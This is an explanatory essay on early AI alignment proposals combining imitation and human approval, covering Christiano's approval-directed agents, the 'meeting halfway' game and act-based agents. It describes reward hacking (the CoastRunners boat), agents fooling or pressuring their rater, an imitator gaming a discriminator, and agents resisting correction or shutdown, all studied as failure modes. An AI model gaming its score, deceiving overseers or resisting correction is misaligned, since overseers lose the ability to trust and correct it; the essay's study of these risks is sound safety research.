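# Early alignment proposals that combined imitating humans with human approval, and how they fared

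## Imitation, approval and maximization before the hybrids

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Between 2015 and 2017, a few researchers in the field looked for designs guided by what a human would do in the machine's place, by how highly a human would rate the action the machine is considering, or by both. The main figures were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the same city. They hoped to keep most of the usefulness of a system that searches freely for the best way to reach a goal, while avoiding most of the danger.

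Their proposals make sense only against the method they were reacting to, which is reinforcement learning.

### Maximizing a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by trial and error. In the basic cycle described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a new observation and a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) writes the policy as π(u|x), the probability of action u in state x. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Because the sum includes future rewards, an action that earns nothing now can still be the right choice if it leads to large rewards later.

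This procedure refers only to the number, which is usually a stand-in for what the designers had in mind. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei gave what became a standard example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

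A burning boat in a video game harms nobody, and a designer who watches the screen will see the problem at once. The worry in alignment is about the same mismatch in a system that is good at planning. Christiano's argument was that a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal ends up working against its users, and so has a reason to hide the error from the people who would fix it. (The simple version of the problem has not gone away either: Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects recent cases of AI agents that cheat on the tests that score them.)

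Clark and Amodei listed several possible remedies for the boat's behavior, including having the agent learn from human demonstrations and having people evaluate what it does. By then Christiano had been writing about both for some time, as general designs for advanced AI.

### Copying the human

Christiano called the simplest imitator a "copycat". It predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. In *Against mimicry*, he supposed that the user operates the machine, such as a robot arm, by remote control, which gives "what the user would do" a clear meaning. The user's outputs then have the same format as the machine's, and the machine can learn to predict them from its own sensor readings. Training pushes the policy π toward the user's probabilities over actions, without using a reward.

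Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of ordinary machine learning already imitates humans, though few people describe it that way. Object-recognition systems copy human labelers, and translation systems copy human translators. Reinforcement learning was the most prominent exception.

Imitation is attractive for safety because a perfect imitator never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to write down human values or understand how the system works inside.

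An obvious objection to imitation is that humans are bad at many of the tasks we want machines to do. Christiano thought this problem was manageable because a system can copy a human who has AI help. One system learns basic motions, a person uses it to do something more complex, and a second system learns to copy what they do together.

Christiano took a different problem much more seriously. In any rich domain, a machine will probably fail to copy people exactly, because it can exceed them in many respects and still fall short in others. Somebody then has to define the best inexact copy, and the natural definitions can give perverse answers. In his example, a robot that can stack blocks only slowly best matches a quick but fallible human by failing every time. Inexact copying also loses the safety guarantee of exact imitation, since a poor copy may well do things the user never would. He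 noted that the usual response is to fall back on maximization, for instance by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior, but this brings back a score that the machine can game.

In 2016 he expected that imitation might stop working as developers applied it to harder problems, but he did not expect it to become dangerous. If it stopped working, he expected developers to replace it or add to it, and the safety concern is about the other methods they would use.

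### Asking what the human would approve of

Christiano had set out the other alternative in *Approval directed agents* (2014), which describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh, whose judgement guides the system. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote the rule as picking the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* to be a good action upon reflection.

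This is still maximization, but Arthur maximizes the rating Hugh would give his action now, whereas a reinforcement learner maximizes the reward its actions will bring later. Consequences still affect Arthur's choices through Hugh, who should rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better. So if Arthur plays chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh may be wrong.

Arthur acts only on what looks good both to him and to Hugh, so the quality of his decisions can't exceed the ability of the weaker of the two. Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh wouldn't then just do the work himself. Arthur mostly predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them, so one Hugh can oversee many agents and spend his own time on other things. The imagined Hugh can take hours over a decision that the real one would have to make in a moment. He can also rate very small steps, such as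 which line of play a chess program should examine next, and many well-chosen small steps may add up to a system much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer for a more powerful successor. Christiano called this bootstrapping, and most of his proposals from these years depend on it.

How cautious Arthur is depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and thinks that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh has to penalize the disaster more than the lost time. If he rates needless caution at 0.995, say, and keeps 0 for driving onto a bridge that falls, staying put has a slightly higher expected rating than driving, so Arthur waits. Christiano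 also suggested that Hugh mark down risky choices even when they turn out well.

The main safety claim was that such an agent fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, and someone notices. Christiano contrasted this with an agent given a misspecified goal, which would pursue that goal with all its ability.

The main worry is that the agent may fool the rater. The 2014 design directly addresses only one of the two ways this could happen, which is tampering with the judging. Arthur could, for example, pressure Hugh into entering high ratings. The design gives him no reason to, because he compares actions by the ratings he predicts for them and doesn't choose an action to change how Hugh rates. A later forum post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, relates this to researcher Abram Demski's observation that an agent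 that evaluates plans with its current standard will generally give a low score to the plan of rewriting that standard.

The other way is to find an action that looks better to Hugh than it is. Christiano granted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions. Hugh's rating would then be an imperfect score, like the points in the boat race. As a remedy, Christiano suggested applying the rule inside the agent as well, so that Arthur takes each step of his reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step. Such an agent would not look for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of its doing so. Christiano thought the most important open question about the idea was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behavior arising somewhere inside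 it.

### Why Christiano wanted both

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano observed that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to be able to fool the user, and that imitation suits very powerful ones, which can successfully copy human behavior. If all of a machine's abilities grew together, a designer could start with approval and switch to imitation once the machine was capable enough.

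Christiano argued that a system's ability to imitate its user and its ability to manipulate them won't grow together. Practical systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and below human level in others, so a system may be able to manipulate its user while being unable to imitate them. For example, a program might have learned from millions of conversations which phrasings persuade people, but be unable to do sound engineering. Neither training method would be safe on its own if this program were asked for a safety report on a bridge. Rewarding approval would tend to produce a report that persuades, while rewarding resemblance to a human engineer's report would produce a flawed copy, with whichever flaws the measure of resemblance fails to detect.

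The argument depends on a guess about which ability develops first. If machines became good at imitating people before they became good at manipulating them, a designer could move from approval to imitation without passing through the dangerous period, and would have much less need of a hybrid. Christiano offered no evidence about the order, but he thought the mixed case likely enough to want a method that covers it. His research note *Reward engineering* listed "combining the benefits of imitation and approval-direction" as a problem to work on. He wanted imitation to protect against perverse instantiation, where a system meets the letter of a goal in a way nobody intended, and approval to provide a flexible training signal that can still guide a system's improvement when it cannot match the human.

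### Two tools for measuring likeness

Any such hybrid needs a way to measure how human-like an action is. Two tools for this recur in the proposals and in later language-model training.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to train a model to produce realistic data, such as images, using two competing neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and making the generator's samples more likely to pass as real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a sample x the value p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x among real and generated samples. A picture three times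 as common in the real data as in the generator's output therefore gets 0.75. In theory, training ends when the two distributions are the same and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample. In practice, the two networks' training has to be balanced, because a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator may collapse into producing only a few kinds of sample. Image generation has largely moved on to other techniques since then, and *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes diffusion as the foundation of many current text-to-image systems. The lasting idea for alignment was that a trained discriminator can judge how closely a model's output resembles real examples, even when nobody knows how to write down the criteria.

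The other tool is a formula. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q. For every possible outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under p and the probability under q. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a human driver stops at 90 percent of amber lights and drives through the other 10 percent, then q = (0.9, 0.1). A machine that drives through half of them has p = (0.5, 0.5), and its divergence from the human is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Other machines have the following divergences:

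| How often the machine drives on | KL divergence from the human |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.11 |
| 10% of the time | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.51 |
| Always | 2.30 |

The penalty is small if the machine never does something that the human does rarely. It is larger, but still finite, if the machine always does something that the human does rarely. It becomes infinite only if the machine gives some probability to an action to which the human gives none, a convention that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states along with the definition. The order of the two distributions also matters, since swapping them changes the 0.51 in the table to 0.37. Language-model training usually puts the model first and the reference it should stay close to second, as here.

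Three lines of work tried to combine imitation and approval. In Christiano's "meeting halfway" game, a human carries out a task in a way that a machine can copy, while a discriminator guesses whether the human or the machine produced each result. Christiano used the term "act-based agents" for a wider family of designs that have no long-term goal of their own and take guidance at each step from what the user would do, approve of or want. Taylor's quantilizer, a form of mild optimization over human-like behavior, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted source, such as a human, might take.

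## 2015: Meeting halfway, a game between a human, a machine and a discriminator

Christiano's most direct attempt to combine imitation and approval was a game between a human and two AI systems. He described it in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a Medium post dated September 19, 2015 in the reference list of Taylor (2016), a survey of open problems in alignment. He was looking for a way to get some of the benefits of both approval-direction and imitation, the two procedures he had been writing about.

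Two companion posts are undated in the copies on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing, but their order seems clear. *Against mimicry* probably came before the game, because it ends by suggesting that direct imitation is worth trying to fix, and the game is an attempt to fix it. The other post, which compares the game with an older algorithm, came after the game, because it calls the game a recent proposal.

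### A copy that always fails

The copycat was appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". But it can do badly when it can't copy its user exactly, like the robot that best matches a block-stacking human by failing every time. *Against mimicry* gives numbers that readers can use to check how this happens.

The human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds on 95 percent of tries. On the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never does.

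Christiano claimed that, by many natural measures, a robot that always fails is more like the human than one that always stacks slowly. One of the three measures he named is the chance that the robot and the human do the same thing on a given try. The failing robot matches the human 5 percent of the time, and the slow one never does.

The KL divergence gives the same ranking. The human fails with probability 0.05, so a robot that always fails has a divergence from the human of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the robot has any chance of stacking slowly, which the human never does, the divergence is infinite.

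Christiano's remaining measure is how hard it is for a discriminator to tell the human and the robot apart. Suppose the discriminator sees one try at a time, and half the tries come from each player. Against the failing robot, its best rule is to guess "human" for a fast stack and "robot" for a collapse. This rule is right about all the robot's tries and 95 percent of the human's, which averages 97.5 percent. Against a robot that always stacks slowly, the discriminator can be right every time.

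| What the robot does | Chance of matching the human | KL(robot‖human) | Best discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

The middle row slightly complicates Christiano's claim, since a robot that fails only as often as the human is no easier to spot than one that always fails. The tie disappears if the discriminator is given one try from each player and must identify which is which, as in the final version of his game. It can then be wrong only when both piles collapse. Its accuracy is still 97.5 percent against the robot that always fails, but rises to about 99.9 percent against the one that fails as often as the human.

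Swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence doesn't help. The divergence is then infinite for every robot in the table, because none of them ever produces a fast stack. If a robot managed one fast stack in a million tries, the divergence would be finite as long as the robot also sometimes knocked the pile over, and lowest if it did so on all the remaining tries. If it stacked slowly on all of them instead, the divergence would still be infinite, because the human sometimes knocks the pile over and the robot never would.

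A designer could repair the example by choosing a measure that treats a slow stack as close to a fast one. Suppose a slow stack and a fast stack are 1 unit apart, and a collapse is 10 units from either. If we pair the two players' outcomes to make the average distance as small as possible, that distance is 1.45 for the robot that always stacks slowly and 9.5 for the one that always fails. But the designer has to know beforehand that speed is unimportant and that a collapse is serious. Knowing what matters is easy for blocks and much harder for an essay, where nobody can list all the differences that matter. In Christiano's game, the human supplies this information by showing which parts of his usual behavior he can give up while still doing the job.

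### How the players move toward each other

The game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* teaches a machine to do some task X. Christiano's example is writing an explanatory document of a given quality and clarity. Nobody needs a formal test for whether a document qualifies. Hugh is again the human overseer and Arthur the AI system, and they are joined by Eva, a second AI system that acts as the discriminator.

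In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who produced which output. The players have different aims:

- Eva tries to guess correctly. In the version with explicit payoffs, she gets 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong.
- Arthur gets the opposite of Eva's payoff, so he tries to make his output look like Hugh's. He needs no other information about what the task is.
- Hugh must always do the task. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva think that his output is Arthur's.

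If Eva is right with probability p, she gets 2p − 1 on average and Arthur gets 1 − 2p. When she can do no better than chance, both average zero.

In ordinary adversarial training, the real examples are fixed and only the generator adapts. In this game, Hugh also adapts the examples he provides. Christiano thought this would help where producing a good output is much harder than recognizing one, so that the machine can't succeed unless Hugh accommodates it.

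The block-stacking problem shows what happens when Hugh does not accommodate Arthur. If Hugh keeps stacking quickly and, as the rules require, never fails, Eva can identify him by his speed. Arthur then loses every round whether he stacks slowly or knocks the pile over, so his payoff gives him no reason to prefer either.

Once Hugh sees that Eva can identify him by his speed, he starts taking 10 seconds to stack. A slow stack could now come from either player, while a collapse would identify Arthur, so Arthur's best policy is to stack slowly every time. Eva can then only guess. Arthur's KL divergence from Hugh falls to zero, while that of a robot that always fails becomes infinite, so the same measures that favored failure now favor success.

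The result depends on Hugh's reliability. A real person will sometimes drop a block even when working slowly. If that happens on 5 percent of tries, a perfect copy will fail just as often, and Eva cannot push Arthur below that rate without making him distinguishable from Hugh.

### What Arthur can learn

Christiano assumed that repeated play would reach an equilibrium in which one player is stuck. If Eva is stuck because she can't tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur has learned the task. This holds if Eva can learn to tell success from failure and Hugh always succeeds, because she could then identify Arthur by his failures.

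The other possibilities are that Arthur can't look like Hugh, or that Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur. When training fails, both are true. Eva has found a rule that divides the ways of doing the task into a set H, which she attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which she attributes to Arthur, and neither of them can find anything that works in the other's set.

Christiano used this to define what the game can teach, which he called the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. The intersection can achieve X if, for every such division that Eva can learn, either Hugh can learn a successful method from set A or Arthur can learn one from set H.

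In the block example, the blocks can be stacked quickly or slowly. Eva has to put the slow stack in one of her sets. If she puts it in A, Hugh can do it, and if she puts it in H, Arthur can. Either way, one of them can cross into the other's set, so the intersection can stack blocks.

In Christiano's example, Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling. Eva puts walking in H and crawling in A, so the intersection can't move at all, even though both players can. The intersection may therefore be much weaker than either player, and it can never do a task that one of them can't do. Christiano thought this was in one sense the best result to hope for, since if the intersection can't do a task, it seems fair to say that Arthur can't do it in a human-like way.

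The definition also depends on how perceptive Eva is. If she saw only where each player started and finished, she couldn't tell walking from crawling, and the intersection would include moving. A less perceptive Eva therefore lets Arthur learn more tasks, but leaves him unconstrained in everything she overlooks. Taylor described an extreme case in which the discriminator understands grammar but not content, so the system trained against it learns to give grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

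### Using the trained system

Playing every round with a human would take far too much work, so *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also describes a version for regular use. It relies on what Christiano called counterfactual oversight, in which the machine tries to act in a way that would do well if it were checked, though it usually isn't.

Arthur receives enough data to understand his situation, including what the users want, and chooses an action x. Usually he carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another AI system flags a possible error, the whole system pauses before x takes effect and calls in Hugh.

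Hugh gets time to study the situation and Eva gets the relevant data, both without seeing x. Hugh can question Eva about how she understands the situation and is likely to judge, and he can also use other AI assistants. He then produces his own action, x′, which has to reflect what he wants Arthur to do and should also look to Eva like Arthur's work. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's.

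Arthur chooses every action to maximize his expected payoff from this comparison, assuming it will happen, so his goal is the same whether Hugh checks one decision in ten or one in ten thousand. But the rate affects how much Arthur and Eva can learn from new examples, so it can't fall to zero in an environment that keeps changing.

Approval enters this design only through Hugh's choice of x′. Hugh decides what counts as doing the task and does it in a way he finds acceptable, while deliberately making himself easy to imitate. Arthur's payoff depends entirely on whether Eva mistakes x for Hugh's work. Nobody rates Arthur's action or its consequences, so unlike some other hybrids, the game doesn't select the most highly rated of several human-like actions.

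The game works better than approval when a program is good at persuasion and poor at engineering. If Arthur writes a bridge safety report that is far more persuasive than anything Hugh would write, a rater might give it top marks, but in the game the extra persuasiveness helps Eva identify him. However, Eva is just as quick to mark Arthur down for improving on Hugh in ways everyone would welcome, which limits how useful he can become.

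To get past this limit, Christiano again turned to bootstrapping. Hugh could work with AI assistants, including earlier versions of Arthur, to give the next Arthur a more capable demonstrator than Hugh alone. Christiano called bootstrapping somewhat more subtle in this setting than for approval-directed agents, and he was less sure how often it would work. There must still be a way of doing each task that both the new Arthur and the assisted Hugh can manage, and help that makes Hugh more capable may also make his work harder to copy.

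### The resemblance to apprenticeship learning

The game resembled existing work in machine learning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered how to teach a machine to drive. They could drive competently, but they didn't think they could write down a reward function that correctly weighed speed, following distance, lane choice and everything else, so their algorithm learns from an expert's demonstrations.

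It starts from a list of features φ, such as whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in, each with a value between 0 and 1. It assumes that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of these, w·φ. For any policy π, the vector μ(π) records how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later moments counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ(π). The algorithm works as follows:

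1. Pick a policy at random and put it on a list.
2. Find the weights w under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin.
3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

If a policy's features are within ε of the expert's, its reward is also within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This includes the true weights, which the algorithm may never find.

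Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator, using two-minute demonstrations of five driving styles. The "nice" style made avoiding collisions its highest priority, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in every case. On the collision feature, the nasty demonstrator scored 0.117 and the learned policy 0.133, while both figures were close to zero for the nice style. Because an imitator is only as safe as the person it imitates, the safety of Christiano's game also depends on Hugh.

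Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the later of Christiano's companion posts, matches parts of this algorithm to the roles in the game. The expert is Hugh, the reinforcement learner in step 4 is Arthur, and the procedure in step 2 is Eva. Abbeel and Ng called Eva's weights a reward function, but the weights also work as a classifier that separates the expert from the machine's attempts so far.

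Christiano was mainly interested in how the game drops Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the learner can optimize any reward in this family as well as the expert can. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then trains to get stars and may finish with very few points, even if he could have scored as well as the human.

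For example, suppose the human averages 0.8 on score and 0.5 on stars, while Arthur can reach 0.8 on score but always gets 0 on stars. Once the list includes a policy that scores 0.8, that policy differs from the human only in stars, so step 2 puts all the weight on stars. The next policy gets no reward for its score and can't get any stars, so it may play in any way. The margin stays at 0.5, so the algorithm never stops.

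Abbeel and Ng's method has a partial safeguard, because it keeps all the policies on the list. A person can choose among them, and in this example would find a good player. Christiano's remedy comes earlier. Hugh finds out what makes Eva guess "human", either by experimenting or, if Eva is a simple linear classifier, by reading the weights. He then stops collecting stars and aims for the highest score he can get without them, so Eva has to look for another difference.

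Hugh can easily give up stars, but other differences will be harder to remove. For example, the machine may move in ways that a person can't reproduce by hand. Christiano suggested that the human could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", which might preserve most of the human's skill without the distinctively human movements. Another idea was to start from the human's path and use an optimization method to search nearby for one that fools Eva.

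The comparison also explains why Eva must train against all of Arthur's past strategies. If she learned to recognize only his latest one, he could switch to another, wait until she had adapted, and switch back, without ever becoming more like Hugh. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by comparing the expert with every policy on the list.

In the same post on Arbital, Christiano suspected that imitating people who have AI help could make full use of a machine's abilities, though he called this a big open question. He worried more that learning to imitate someone doing a task is often harder than learning the task itself. Taylor similarly worried that a system imitating an engineer designing a new jet engine may need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and that building this model could be harder than learning to design engines. Meeting halfway reduces the difficulty because Hugh can leave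 out whatever is hard to copy, but Arthur still has to look like Hugh in everything that remains.

### How far the safety argument goes

Christiano's main safety claim was that no process in the game optimizes for anything in the outside world. Eva's goal is to guess correctly, Arthur's is to make her guess wrongly, and only Hugh makes choices for their results. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. A reinforcement learner that earns reward from later events has a reason to bring those events about by any means it can find. But when Hugh checks one of Arthur's actions, it hasn't happened yet, so its effects can't influence the payoff.

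The claim is about the goal the designers set. It holds for the finished system only if Arthur optimizes his payoff in each comparison separately. If training produced an Arthur who also optimized for payoffs in later rounds, he could gain by using his unchecked actions to influence Hugh or interfere with Eva. The rules don't reward him for this, but they don't guarantee that a learning algorithm will produce an Arthur who optimizes only for the current comparison.

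Arthur can also still exploit a score, which is Eva's guess. Suppose she has noticed that Hugh uses many technical terms. Arthur can use even more, and for a while she may be wrong more than half the time. In the ideal game this doesn't last, because Eva learns from her mistakes and Arthur can do no better in the long run than match Hugh. A rater whose standards don't change wouldn't correct this kind of exaggeration. But the protection depends on how well Eva keeps learning, and it doesn't cover anything she never notices.

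Eva also provides a more direct safeguard. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will take it as a sign that Arthur chose it. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions. The designers can also block any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's.

The blocking is likely to matter more than the incentive. Suppose Arthur copies Hugh perfectly except that once in a thousand decisions he does something disastrous, which Hugh would do once in a million. An ideal Eva who sees the disastrous action will be 99.9 percent sure that it is Arthur's, and the filter will block it. But these rare cases raise her overall accuracy only from 50 percent to about 50.05 percent and lower Arthur's score by about a thousandth of a point per round, which gives him very little incentive to change. A real Eva might have seen few or no such actions,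 and would have to recognize the danger from her general understanding of the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in general to seeking safety in arrangements of several AIs. Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives* quotes him as saying that someone who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't "imagine you can do it safely with 2 or more AIs". Christiano took this to be aimed at work like his and thought it an important mistake. For this game, he has a reasonable reply. Eva doesn't need to know how to do the task safely, because Hugh supplies the example, and recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. But the objection has some force where Eva's judgement is the only protection, as with dangers Hugh can't see.

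Plain imitation may also have been safer than *Against mimicry* suggests. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016, and found fault with all of them. If they are right, a copy doesn't have to be exact to avoid the worst outcomes. The game would then be useful mostly for getting competent work out of machines that copy badly, such as the slow robot.

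Christiano had practical doubts of his own. As with other adversarial networks, Eva and Arthur need to be roughly equal in ability. If Eva is much stronger, she catches everything Arthur tries, and he can't tell which of his attempts came closer. If she is much weaker, he can satisfy her with a superficial copy. The human in the game also has to be roughly matched with them, but can't practice for millions of rounds.

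Hugh must also understand Eva well enough to know what she is looking for. Christiano suggested giving him detailed feedback so that he could learn by trial and error, building Eva as a transparent model, or training her to explain her judgements. Her explanations would need particular care, because she does better when Hugh fails to disguise himself, which gives her a reason to mislead him. Eva can commit to a classifier before Hugh chooses his action, as noted in the comparison with Abbeel and Ng. Hugh then has to understand only that classifier, and he can test it himself.

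Christiano expected that Hugh would need extensive help from AI assistants on difficult tasks, both to understand Eva and to find an action that would pass as Arthur's. That weakens the claim that all the optimization takes place in Hugh's decisions, since the assistants would then do much of the searching. If Hugh adopts an assistant's plan without fully understanding it, the plan becomes part of the example that Arthur learns to copy, and Eva has no reason to object to it.

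## 2015–2016: Act-based agents and why their errors were expected to stay small

While he was working on ways to combine imitation and approval, Christiano also asked what the two had in common. By then he had discussed three kinds of learning system:

- An imitation learner takes the action that the user would tell it to take.
- An approval-directed agent takes the action that the user would most approve of.
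- A narrow value learner takes the action that the user would prefer it to take, given what the user wants from the task at hand.

Each of these agents is guided by the user's view of the step it is about to take, which Christiano thought was the interesting thing about them for safety. He called them act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky, who also criticized the idea.

The three can act differently in the same situation. Suppose a program answers email for someone who is usually curt with clients and regrets it later. An imitator sends a curt reply because the user would. An approval-directed agent sends the reply the user would rate highest after some thought, which is probably more polite. A narrow value learner works out that the user wants to keep the client and move a meeting to Thursday, and sends whatever reply best achieves both.

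The term "act-based" therefore covers several designs, including imitation and approval, but its definition doesn't specify how to combine them or require an agent to choose actions that are both human-like and highly rated. Christiano nevertheless made the same safety argument for all three designs.

### How far ahead a preference looks

Christiano used a chess move to explain how these agents differ from ordinary goal-directed ones. Someone choosing a move for a machine might think castling looks best. They may also have preferences about the move's consequences (they don't want to lose the bishop), about winning the game, about the respect a win would bring their research team, and about living a fulfilling life. These preferences run from narrow to broad. They could also have even narrower preferences about each step of the reasoning that leads the machine to its move.

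An act-based agent works near the narrow end. A machine that aimed directly at giving its owner a fulfilling life might find much better ways to do so than playing chess, but the owner would have little idea what it would do next.

A short-term preference is about what to do next, but the user may still think about it for a long time. A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a chess program. Its long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move that its neural network suggests immediately. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it picks after searching through many continuations. Similarly, an act-based agent can be guided by what its user, after thinking hard, would want it to do next.

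Christiano admitted that he wasn't sure what the key difference between act-based and traditional agents was. Many things change together as preferences get broader, and he couldn't say at what scale errors stop being harmless or at what scale a machine can learn the preferences at all. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* quotes this admission among other doubts about whether such agents can exist.

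### Why a rough model of the user might be enough

The safety argument starts from the claim that a machine needs to know little about people to avoid the worst mistakes. Users wouldn't kill themselves to get a task done, wouldn't approve of a machine killing them to do it, and wouldn't want to be killed as a means to any other goal. Even a very vague model of humans is enough to predict this. A system with a roughly correct model will also predict that the user wants it to ask when it is unsure and doesn't want it to manipulate them. If it acts on these predictions, the user learns about its remaining errors and can correct them.

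Christiano pictured the right behavior as surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviors that are good enough and that all lead to the same place in the long run. Designers would only have to land somewhere in it. A bad outcome would require a badly wrong model of the user or, more likely, a serious mistake in the underlying framework.

The argument depends on some predictions being much easier than others. Suppose a machine is renovating a house and has wrongly learned that the owner likes open-plan rooms. If its goal is a house that fits this taste, it has a reason to knock down a wall while the owner is out, because the owner would otherwise stop it. An act-based agent with the same mistaken belief has to predict what the owner would think if it knocked down a wall without asking. Most people would object to that whether or not they like open-plan rooms, so the agent asks first and the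 owner corrects the mistake.

*Approval directed agents* had already made part of this case. Christiano wrote that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that the overseer tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. He also suggested that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult him even if it already knows what he wants, so that it will also consult him when it only thinks it knows.

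*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) extended the argument. Christiano called an agent corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Many researchers expected an advanced agent to resist changes to its goal, since an agent with a new goal would do less to achieve the old one. Christiano thought act-based agents generally wouldn't resist, because they follow the overseer's preferences, including those about whether they resist. Such an agent would turn off when the overseer pressed the off button because the overseer prefers it to.

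He contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it shares with the overseer. A slight difference between their values could make them adversaries, and the agent would stop accepting correction. The contrast between the two kinds of agent also matters when AI systems design their successors. An agent with a distorted goal will tend to pass the distortion on, but a corrigible agent with a distorted picture of the overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like the picture to improve, so it tries to build a successor with a better one.

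Christiano's claim was mostly about situations like those the system met in training. A learned model of the overseer can fail in unfamiliar situations, and he granted that corrigibility learned in the same way doesn't adequately protect against such failures. He looked to adversarial training to address them. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them.

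### No more foresight than the user

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, which Christiano called a fundamental drawback. He added that in some sense this is why they are robust. If people can't understand how an action helps them, the machine doesn't take it, and this rules out brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. The machine can behave wisely only if its users are wise, and they would need to be roughly its intellectual peers.

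He thought this might be a realistic goal. Users can draw on any available technology, including other act-based agents, and can delegate the job to people they trust, such as engineers at Google. It also seemed fine to him if a person took a few days over a decision the machine could make in a few seconds.

Three days, however, is 86,400 times as long as three seconds, so a user who never slept could check only about one decision in 86,400. The agent would have to predict the user's view of all the others. Giving users more time to think improves their judgements but makes the agent depend more on its predictions.

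Christiano didn't expect people to keep up indefinitely. He wanted an arrangement that would last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable and all contemporary thinking about AI was obsolete.

Steven Byrnes restates the limit in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, with the example of an AI meant to invent futuristic nanotechnology. The AI may consider a line of research that its human supervisor has never heard of and couldn't follow. A learned imitation of that supervisor, built into the AI to judge its plans, couldn't evaluate the idea either. Christiano again answered with bootstrapping, but Byrnes doubts that Christiano's proposed methods would work very well.

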